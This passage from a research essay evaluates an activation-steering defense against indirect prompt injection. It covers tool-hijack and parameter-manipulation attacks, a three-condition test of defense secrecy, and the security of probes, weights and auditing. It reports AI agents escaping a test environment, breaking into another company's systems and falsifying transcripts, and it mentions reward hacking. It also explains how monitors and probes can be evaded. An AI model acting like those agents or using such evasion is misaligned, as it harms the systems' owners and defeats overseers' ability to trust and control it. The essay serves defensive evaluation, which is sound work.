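Russinovich distinguishes two kinds of indirect prompt injection, the planted instructions that CounterSteer is meant to suppress. In a tool hijack, the planted text makes the agent take an action the user didn't ask for, such as emailing an outside address when the task was only to summarize messages. In parameter manipulation, the agent takes the requested action, but with a value the attacker chose. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, give the example of an agent settling a dispute over a damaged item. The platform's records authorize a refund of $899.99, but the buyer claims in the submitted evidence that the correct amount is $1,074.99.

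Written as a formula, CounterSteer's edit to the activation h of each token that a tool returns is

h′ = ‖h‖ · (h − c·d̂) / ‖h − c·d̂‖

Here d̂ is the fitted direction with length 1, c is a fixed strength, and ‖h‖ is the length of h. For example, if h = (3, 4), d̂ = (1, 0) and c = 3, the subtraction gives (0, 4), and rescaling it to the original length of 5 gives (0, 5). The software does not directly edit the user's request or the words the model writes.

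Russinovich accepted a direction only if subtracting it made the model obey planted instructions less often and adding it made the model obey them more often. On Llama 3.1 8B, adding the direction raised the rate of obedience from 13.5% to 55.8%.

Most of the attacks targeted GPT-OSS-20B. On AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for agents, CounterSteer lowered the share of injections that succeeded against this model from 47.5% to 7.9%, and the agent kept about 94% of its performance on ordinary tasks. In all 14 remaining successes, the user had told the agent to follow instructions in the retrieved text, which CounterSteer isn't meant to prevent. But nobody designed the benchmark's attacks with CounterSteer in mind, so we can learn little from these figures about how it would fare against an attacker who knows how it works.

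### Attackers with and without the vector

Russinovich first gave several attackers the same basic method, which was to add a short string of tokens to a planted instruction and improve the string using gradients. A gradient estimates how changes to the input would affect the chance of a chosen output, so a program can keep replacing tokens to make that output more likely. Computing gradients requires the weights, which are public for GPT-OSS-20B.

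The attackers all attempted tool hijacks but differed in what they knew about the vector. One optimized strings on the undefended model. Another followed CounterSteer's published recipe, obtained a vector whose cosine similarity to the deployed one was 0.974 to 0.977, and optimized strings on a private copy of the model defended with that vector. A third received the exact vector and strength.

| What the attacker had | Successes with the defense | 95% interval | Successes of the same text without the defense |
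|---|---|---|---|
| No vector | 0 of 8 | 0–32.4% | 5 of 8 |
| Rebuilt vector | 0 of 12 | 0–24.2% | 5 of 12 |
| Exact vector, early run | 0 of 16 | 0–19.4% | — |
| Exact vector, main run | 2 of 52 | 1.1–13.0% | 22 of 52 |

The exact vector didn't let this attacker defeat the defense at will. It is harder to tell whether the vector helped at all. If every attacker's true success rate were 2 in 52, an attacker with 12 attempts would still have about a 62% chance of failing every time. The main run also allowed up to 500 optimization steps, while the attacker with the rebuilt vector had 250. An early run gave the attacker the exact vector and 250 steps, and it produced no successes either. The two runs with 250 steps therefore showed no difference, but with so few samples, the real difference could be more than ten percentage points.

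One of the two successful attacks is evidence that knowing the vector can help an attacker. Its string worked on the defended model but not on the undefended one, so the optimization apparently found a weakness that the edit created.

The attacker with the rebuilt vector couldn't defeat their own defended copy, even with full access to its gradients. This suggests they failed against the deployed defense because the attack was too weak, not because their vector was slightly wrong.

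Rebuilding the vector was easier than it might be for a real attacker. The published recipe selects its examples in a fixed way, so the rebuilt vector came from the same 24 samples as the original, and the attacker reused some quantities from the released files. When Russinovich fitted the direction on 36 samples instead, including the original 24, its similarity to the deployed vector fell to between 0.884 and 0.909. An operator who kept its fitting data private might therefore gain some protection, but nobody has tested an attack with this less accurate copy.

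### Why the gradient results may be too favorable

A failed gradient attack is weak evidence that a defense is secure. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) explains that a defense can make optimization fail without reducing the number of inputs that would defeat it. This kind of optimization is especially difficult against language models because text consists of separate tokens, and a small change in wording can have a large, unpredictable effect.

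Russinovich's experiments show signs of this problem. On the undefended model, the strings from the main run succeeded on 22 of the 52 samples, while the plain instruction alone succeeded on 26. The program had optimized the strings for the defended model, so this isn't a fair test of their strength, but it gives no reason to think the attack was strong. The attack was also narrow, since it changed only the string after the instruction and ran only once per sample.

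The most obvious use of a leaked vector might be to search for wordings whose activations have only a small component along it. Russinovich lists this as untested. Optimizing through the defended model uses the vector indirectly, but a search designed to find such wordings might do better.

The gradient attacks on parameter manipulation were inconclusive. An attacker with the exact vector succeeded on 1 of 52 samples, and the plain instruction produced the same result on that sample. However, the attack was designed to make the model act immediately, whereas the model reasoned first in all 306 successful manipulations that Russinovich examined. A second version was designed to make it act after some reasoning, but most of the optimization runs didn't converge, and the only apparent success was a scoring error.

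The results for a second model, Qwen3-30B, were also inconclusive. The attacker had the exact vector and failed on all 16 samples, but the confidence interval includes success rates up to about 21%. Of the 48 optimization runs, 31 were still improving when they reached the step limit. Even without the defense, the optimized strings worked on 11 samples, only one more than the plain instruction.

Russinovich also tried an attack that exploits the defense's formula. CounterSteer always subtracts the same amount, so it has less effect on longer activations. Doubling the activation in the earlier example gives (6, 8), and subtracting 3·d̂ then leaves (3, 8), which still has a substantial component along d̂. In one set of parameter manipulations, making activations effectively 25% longer would have raised the success rate from 9.6% to 59.6%. But the attackers could not achieve this with text.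 Across 14 ways of constructing the text, the largest increase in length at the tokens carrying the instruction was 0.6%.

### Changing the wording instead

The most successful attack in this part of the evaluation required neither the vector nor gradients. The attacker tried 24 wordings of each planted instruction, varying the claimed authority and the voice, and looked only at what the defended agent did. Each kind of attack had 18 samples, and a sample counted as broken if any wording worked.

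The search broke 3 of the 18 tool-hijack samples and 13 of the 18 parameter-manipulation samples. Individual attempts succeeded 0.7% of the time for tool hijacks and 30.3% for parameter manipulation. The defense still helped against parameter manipulation, since the same search on the undefended model broke all 18 samples and 70.8% of attempts succeeded.

These rates aren't directly comparable with 2 of 52, because the two attacks used different sets of samples and different numbers of attempts. The gradient attacker submitted one optimized text per sample, while the wording search had 24 chances. If each attempt had an independent 0.7% chance of success, at least one of 24 attempts would succeed on about 15.5% of samples, which is close to the observed 3 in 18. The number of attempts could explain most of the difference for tool hijacks.

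The success rate also depends on how success is defined. In the wording search, the agent only had to carry out the planted action or use a manipulated value. When Russinovich required it to deliver the attacker's exact text, only 2 of the 864 attempts across both searches succeeded. But this standard is hard to meet even without the defense. The search on the undefended model met it for only 3 of the 18 parameter-manipulation samples.

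An attacker who has the vector can also run the wording search. Given the same 24 attempts on these samples, they could break at least the same 3 and 13. So 2 of 52 measures how well one attack used the vector, and it isn't an upper limit on what an informed attacker could do.

### The main weakness did not depend on disclosure

The 24 wordings came from the same design that Russinovich used to fit the direction, so this attacker knew something about how it was made. But some of the most effective wordings mildly presented the false value as a routine correction, and an attacker could think of those without reading the paper.

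CounterSteer reduced the success of parameter manipulations that claimed authority by 65% to 79%, but that of plain instructions by only 34%. Russinovich's explanation is that the direction came from examples in which planted instructions claimed various degrees of authority.

The effect of the planted text may also become visible too late for CounterSteer to stop it. Russinovich trained probes to predict whether the model would go along with a parameter manipulation. A probe applied to the activations of the planted text scored 0.527, barely above chance. Probes applied to the activations while the model was writing the manipulated value scored 0.82 to 0.90. The model typically quoted the planted sentence in its reasoning and adopted it later. CounterSteer edits only the text that tools return, and adding a second edit while the model wrote its answer reduced broken samples only from 13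 to 11.

A different kind of probe might find an earlier signal, so this doesn't prove that the model decides late. But it suggests why secrecy would not help. The attack succeeds because subtracting the direction doesn't reliably stop the model from adopting the false value, and keeping the direction secret wouldn't change that.

Other defenses have similar weaknesses. The same wording search broke 17 of 18 samples against one alternative that edits the model's internal state and all 18 against another that marks untrusted text. It broke only 1 of 18 against a model fine-tuned to ignore injections, but that model's training had included the same kinds of wording. Zhang and colleagues tested other defenses on 90 cases in which planted text is meant to corrupt the user's task. With one defense that restricts the actions an agent can take, 15.4% of attacks succeeded, compared with 17.0% without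 a defense. They didn't test CounterSteer, but their results suggest that this weakness isn't specific to activation steering.

An automated attacker that repeatedly rewrote its injections was also tested without the vector. On GPT-OSS-20B, it succeeded 67.3% of the time against the undefended agent and 17.5% of the time against CounterSteer. Its starting texts alone had succeeded 14.7% of the time against CounterSteer, so rewriting them added little. The defense did worst on banking tasks, where the attack succeeded 45.8% of the time with a false bill item that contained no instruction. CounterSteer helped less on Llama 3.1 8B, where it lowered this attacker's success rate only from 37.7% to 30.7%.

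### The tradition of adaptive evaluation

These experiments follow the tradition of testing defenses against adaptive attackers, who know the defense and design their attacks around it. This assumption is close to Kerckhoffs's principle, except that the strongest attacker here also gets the secret vector.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that seven of nine defenses for image classifiers relied on making gradients useless to attackers. They listed black-box attacks outperforming white-box ones as a warning sign of this. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues broke 12 defenses for language models by adapting their attacks to each one, succeeding more than 90% of the time against most of them.

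CounterSteer's results show why testing with old attacks isn't enough. Russinovich replayed 2,018 texts from a public prompt-injection contest, each of which had beaten at least one defense there. In 2,052 trials, they succeeded 128 times on undefended GPT-OSS-20B and never with CounterSteer. But the contestants had written them to beat other models and defenses. Trying 24 wordings against CounterSteer itself was enough to find successful attacks.

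### Withheld, rebuilt and disclosed

The comparison in this case study suggests a test for any defense that keeps a vector, probe or other secret. Run the same attack under three conditions:

1. **Withheld.** The attacker knows how the defense works but doesn't have the secret.
2. **Rebuilt.** The attacker makes their own version from public weights, published methods and data they collect themselves.
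3. **Disclosed.** The attacker has the exact secret.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) used a similar set of attackers to test programs that detect manipulated images. The least informed attacker didn't know that a detector existed. The second knew how the detector worked and trained a substitute on separate data. The best informed had the detector itself.

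The pattern of success rates shows what the secret contributes:

| Withheld | Rebuilt | Disclosed | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | The defense resists this attack without secrecy |
| Low | Low | High | The exact secret protects the system, as a key would |
| Low | High | High | Secrecy works only against attackers who can't rebuild the secret |
| High | High | High | The defense fails with or without secrecy |

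All three attackers need the same samples, the same definition of success, and the same budget of computing time and attempts on the live system. Otherwise, a difference in success rates could come from unequal resources. The budget should also be large, because a weak attack can make every condition look safe. Each attacker should also try the methods available to those who know less, since a better-informed attacker can always ignore the extra information. If the disclosed condition still has a clearly lower success rate than the withheld one, the attack needs improvement.

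By this test, CounterSteer's results for tool hijacks are closest to the first row, although the budgets differed and the gradient attack may have been weak. Its results for parameter manipulation are closest to the last row, because the wording search broke 13 of 18 samples without the vector.

Nasr and colleagues provide another partial example with MELON, a defense that runs an agent a second time with a hidden task in place of the user's request. If the agent takes the same action both times, MELON attributes it to planted text. An attack that wasn't designed for MELON succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 95% for one that used full knowledge of its design. Keeping the design secret would therefore block some attacks, but most would still succeed.

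Carlini and Wagner point out that the rebuilt condition is informative only if attackers fail when the vector is withheld and succeed when it is disclosed. An operator can therefore test those two conditions first and add the rebuilt one if the results differ.

Detecting a small difference takes more samples than the CounterSteer experiments used. Suppose the attacker fails on every sample without the secret and succeeds on 4% with it. To detect this difference, a standard paired test needs at least six samples that change from failure to success, since the chance of six changes all going the same way by luck is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. At a rate of 4%, that would take about 150 samples.

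## What does secrecy gain and cost the operator of a closed model?

The operator of a closed model keeps private the weights, the software that runs the model, any steering vectors it adds, and the probes it uses to detect misuse. The weights are far more valuable to an attacker than the refusal direction. Anyone with the weights can compute that direction, but an attacker who has only the direction can't use it to recover the weights or to change activations on someone else's machine.

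### Why the weights matter more than the direction

| What leaks | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|
| The refusal direction | Little, since they can still only send text |
| A probe | Little without the model's activations, but more if a public model produces similar ones |
| The weights | A private copy with no probes or usage limits, from which they can remove refusal |
| Control of the serving software | The power to switch off steering vectors and probes |

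The American research organization RAND wrote in 2024 that compromised weights would give an attacker "direct access to the crown jewels" of a developer's work. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), explains that a thief could immediately run and fine-tune the stolen model without doing their own research.

An operator can't rely on a secret direction as a backup if the weights are stolen, because the theft exposes the direction too. A break-in might also expose any steering vectors stored with the weights.

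A direction is harder to guard than the weights because it is so much smaller. At two bytes per number, a direction of 4,096 numbers takes up about 8 kilobytes, while the weights of a model with 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes, about 17 million times as much. An employee could email the direction, but stealing the weights means moving a very large file off guarded servers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make a similar point about research methods, which one person can memorize or mention at a party. The experts they consulted rated leaks through people as highly feasible for attackers at every level of capability.

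A direction is also worth less than most company secrets. A stolen training method could improve every model a rival builds, whereas a refusal direction works mainly in the model it came from and loses its value when the operator retires that model. The operator would usually do better to put that effort into guarding the weights.

The weights aren't perfectly safe either. Irregular's summary *Securing AI Model Weights* counts 38 distinct ways to attack them. Irregular is a security company whose chief executive co-wrote RAND's 2024 report, which also defines five levels of security. According to the speaker in *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, level 3 is meant to stop criminal groups and insiders, and level 5 is meant for a company that a national government has made a priority target. The speaker guessed that most leading companies were between levels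 2 and 3, though companies don't publish this information. If the guess is roughly right, a determined government might be able to steal the weights, and keeping a direction secret wouldn't reduce the damage.

Control of the serving software matters because an insider who can change it could switch off a probe without knowing any of its numbers. Any monitor, including a probe, also fails if nobody switches it on. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its existing monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in if it had been running. That system read the agents' written reasoning, not their activations.

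### What companies publish about their monitors

Secrecy is easier to defend for probes than for refusal directions, because the operator chooses what a probe reads and can replace the probe without changing the model. Monitoring activations is also becoming more important. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so monitors that read only text may miss more. Anthropic already runs some monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey says these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary defense.

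Anthropic has published a good deal about its probes. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, its researchers describe a system for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which a linear probe scores every exchange while the model is answering. If the score passes a threshold, a separate classifier examines the exchange, and the system combines the two results:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

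In a month-long trial that began in December 2025, the probe passed about 5.5% of real traffic to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. The researchers published their training method but not the probe's learned weights. The classifier never examines exchanges that score below the probe's threshold, so a leaked probe could matter more than its share of the final score suggests.

Kramár and colleagues disclose similar details about Google's probes for Gemini. They give formulas for several designs but say only that the probes read a layer "from the middle of the model".

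Anthropic also withholds details of a monitor that isn't a probe. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses the safety of each conversation after it responds. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful. The paper gives only an illustrative version of the instruction that Claude receives.

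These companies follow Kerckhoffs's principle fairly closely, since they publish the mechanism and withhold the part they can change. Some researchers want to share more. SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* (2026) describes GAVEL, a research project that aims to create an open collection of detection rules, like those that security teams share for recognizing malware. Each rule combines simple concepts, so a rule for detecting phishing might include "create content" and "personal information". Operators could share such rules without revealing their probes, because every model has its own coordinates and each operator would presumably need its own way of detecting the concepts.

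### What would a leaked probe reveal?

A stolen probe isn't much use by itself if the model's weights are secret, because an attacker who can only send text can't see the activations the probe scores. Notes on which kinds of misuse the probe misses might be more useful to the attacker than the probe.

The risk is greater when an operator serves a public model or a close variant of one. An attacker can then compute activations on their own machine, and if they know the probe, they can calculate its scores and generally find harmful text that it misses. Keeping the probe secret makes this harder, but the attacker might be able to train a similar one.

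Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) suggests that an attacker with the weights might be able to build a useful copy of a probe fairly easily, without the operator's training data. Goodfire, an interpretability company, studied reward hacking, in which a model games the measure of success instead of doing the task. It found a direction associated with reward hacking by taking a difference in means over simple synthetic code examples, and its probes generalized well beyond their training data.

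### Does retraining a probe create a new secret?

An operator can easily replace a leaked probe, but the new one may be nearly the same. For the basic linear probe that Kramár and colleagues describe, the training loss has only one minimum if it includes a small penalty on large weights. Retraining on the same data with a different random seed should therefore produce almost the same probe, which wouldn't restore secrecy.

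New data would change the probe somewhat. Suppose the old probe's weights w and the new probe's weights w′ both have length 1, and their cosine similarity is ρ. Then

w′ = ρw + √(1 − ρ²)u

where u has length 1 and is perpendicular to w. If an attacker's text lowers the old probe's score by 10 by shifting activations along w alone, it lowers the new probe's score by 10ρ. When researchers in earlier sections estimated a direction again from different data, the similarity was often around 0.9, which would leave the attacker with a reduction of 9. Real text shifts activations in many directions at once, so the reduction could be larger or smaller. Those estimates were also mostly differences in means, and trained probes may vary more.

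Nonlinear probes, which process activations with a small neural network, probably give an operator more variety than linear ones. Kramár and colleagues found that the performance of their probes, especially nonlinear ones, varied enough between random seeds that it was worth training many and keeping the best. But two probes can differ in overall accuracy and still miss much of the same harmful text, so the finding doesn't show that an attack on one would fail against another.

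The operator could also change which layers the probe reads, but this might make it less accurate. In Anthropic's experiments, about 1.4% of a set of earlier attacks succeeded against a probe that read every layer, and probes that read fewer layers consistently did worse.

Combining monitors is more promising than replacing one, and it helps even if nothing is secret. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a probe and a separate classifier together stopped more attacks than either did alone. Their scores agreed less closely than those of two separate classifiers, so each was more likely to catch the other's mistakes.

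An operator could run many probes because each takes little computation. Anthropic's researchers estimate that a probe on every layer of a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. But several probes trained on the same data might share the same weaknesses. Kramár and colleagues warn that their techniques, which include pairing a probe with a language model, do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks.

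### The costs of secrecy

Secrecy limits what outside testers can learn. Red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, spent about 1,700 hours on Anthropic's production system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability but no universal jailbreak (here, a single method that got detailed answers to all eight target questions). These are good results, but the red-teamers worked by submitting queries, so they tested only the withheld condition of the three in the previous section. Their results can't show how much the protection depends on keeping the probe secret.

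Who does the testing also matters. Participants in Anthropic's bounty program found no universal jailbreaks for an earlier version of the system, which had no probe. Experts outside the program did find some, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

Operators can do more of this testing themselves than they once could. Anthropic says in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it has met its goal of building an internal system that matches or exceeds its bounty participants at finding jailbreaks. It compared the two on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September 2026. An internal team can have full access to a secret probe with little extra risk of a leak. But the operator still decides what to test and what to report.

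Without outside checks, an operator may overrate its defense. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) notes that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers don't understand well how effective they are or what their limits are. A defense can also have flaws that matter even if attackers never learn the secret. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones, a flaw that an operator testing only short prompts would have missed.

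Limited access can also make an incident harder to investigate. According to Henry, the evaluation group METR and the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the July break-in. Their evidence was mainly about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' writing, and METR found that the agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Activations might have been harder for the agents to edit. However, METR couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either, so the problem wasn't simply that OpenAI kept outsiders away. Henry adds that methods for reading activations are still immature for incidents this complex.

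Secrecy can also slow research on defenses, depending on what the operator withholds. Kramár and colleagues started from other researchers' published probe designs and developed one that was more accurate on long prompts. They needed to know how the earlier probes worked but didn't need their learned weights. Withholding a design would therefore slow research much more than withholding a particular probe's weights.

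### Deciding what to publish

When Arditi and colleagues published their method for removing refusal, they argued that it made this only marginally easier, since fine-tuning already worked, and didn't substantially change the risks of releasing weights. They also argued that policymakers and researchers needed a scientific consensus on the limits of current safety techniques.

The researchers who published the method may have underestimated how much easier it would make misuse, given the thousands of abliterated models that people have since uploaded. But others might well have published it soon afterward, and the work also helped defenders. Several defenses in the fifth section exist because their designers knew what kind of attack they had to resist.

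These arguments support publishing methods, especially for open models, where anyone can measure the direction anyway. They are weaker as arguments for publishing the numbers in a closed model's probe or refusal direction. Outside researchers couldn't do much with those numbers because they can't see the model's activations. An attacker would usually gain little from them too, but could gain more if the developer later released a closely related model. An operator can therefore reasonably withhold the numbers, as long as its safety case doesn't assume they will stay secret.

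### Confidential access for auditors

When disclosure is voluntary, readers see only what the company chooses to reveal. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praises Anthropic for revealing a lot of information in August 2026 that it didn't have to, some of it alarming. This favorable view assumes that the company didn't leave out the worst, which auditors with confidential access could check.

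monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose that independent evaluators work inside a developer and test specific claims about its monitors. The first claim is that monitors cover every internal use of the developer's AI, which OpenAI's apparently did not in July. Another is that monitors would detect an AI system running inside the company without authorization. Their organization, Apollo Research, has announced a first pilot with OpenAI.

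Confidential evidence can change an auditor's conclusions. In its October 2026 review of part of Anthropic's risk report, METR judged the company's monitoring weaker than public evidence suggested, partly because of examples withheld from the public version.

Embedded evaluators could also measure how much a defense depends on secrecy. They could run the withheld, rebuilt and disclosed attacks from the previous section on the developer's own machines, then publish the three success rates but not the probe. They wouldn't need a copy of the weights, since the "de facto white-box" access described in the first section lets outsiders run tests on a model without one. For the results to be useful to the public, the evaluators would have to be free to publish unfavorable ones.

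The main security risk of using outside evaluators is that more people would have access to the secret. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartmentalization, or dividing information so that few people know all of it, and outside evaluators would make this harder. A probe is relatively safe to show them because it is of little use without the model and the operator can replace it afterward. But the replacement may be very similar, so the operator should let evaluators run the probe without giving them a copy.
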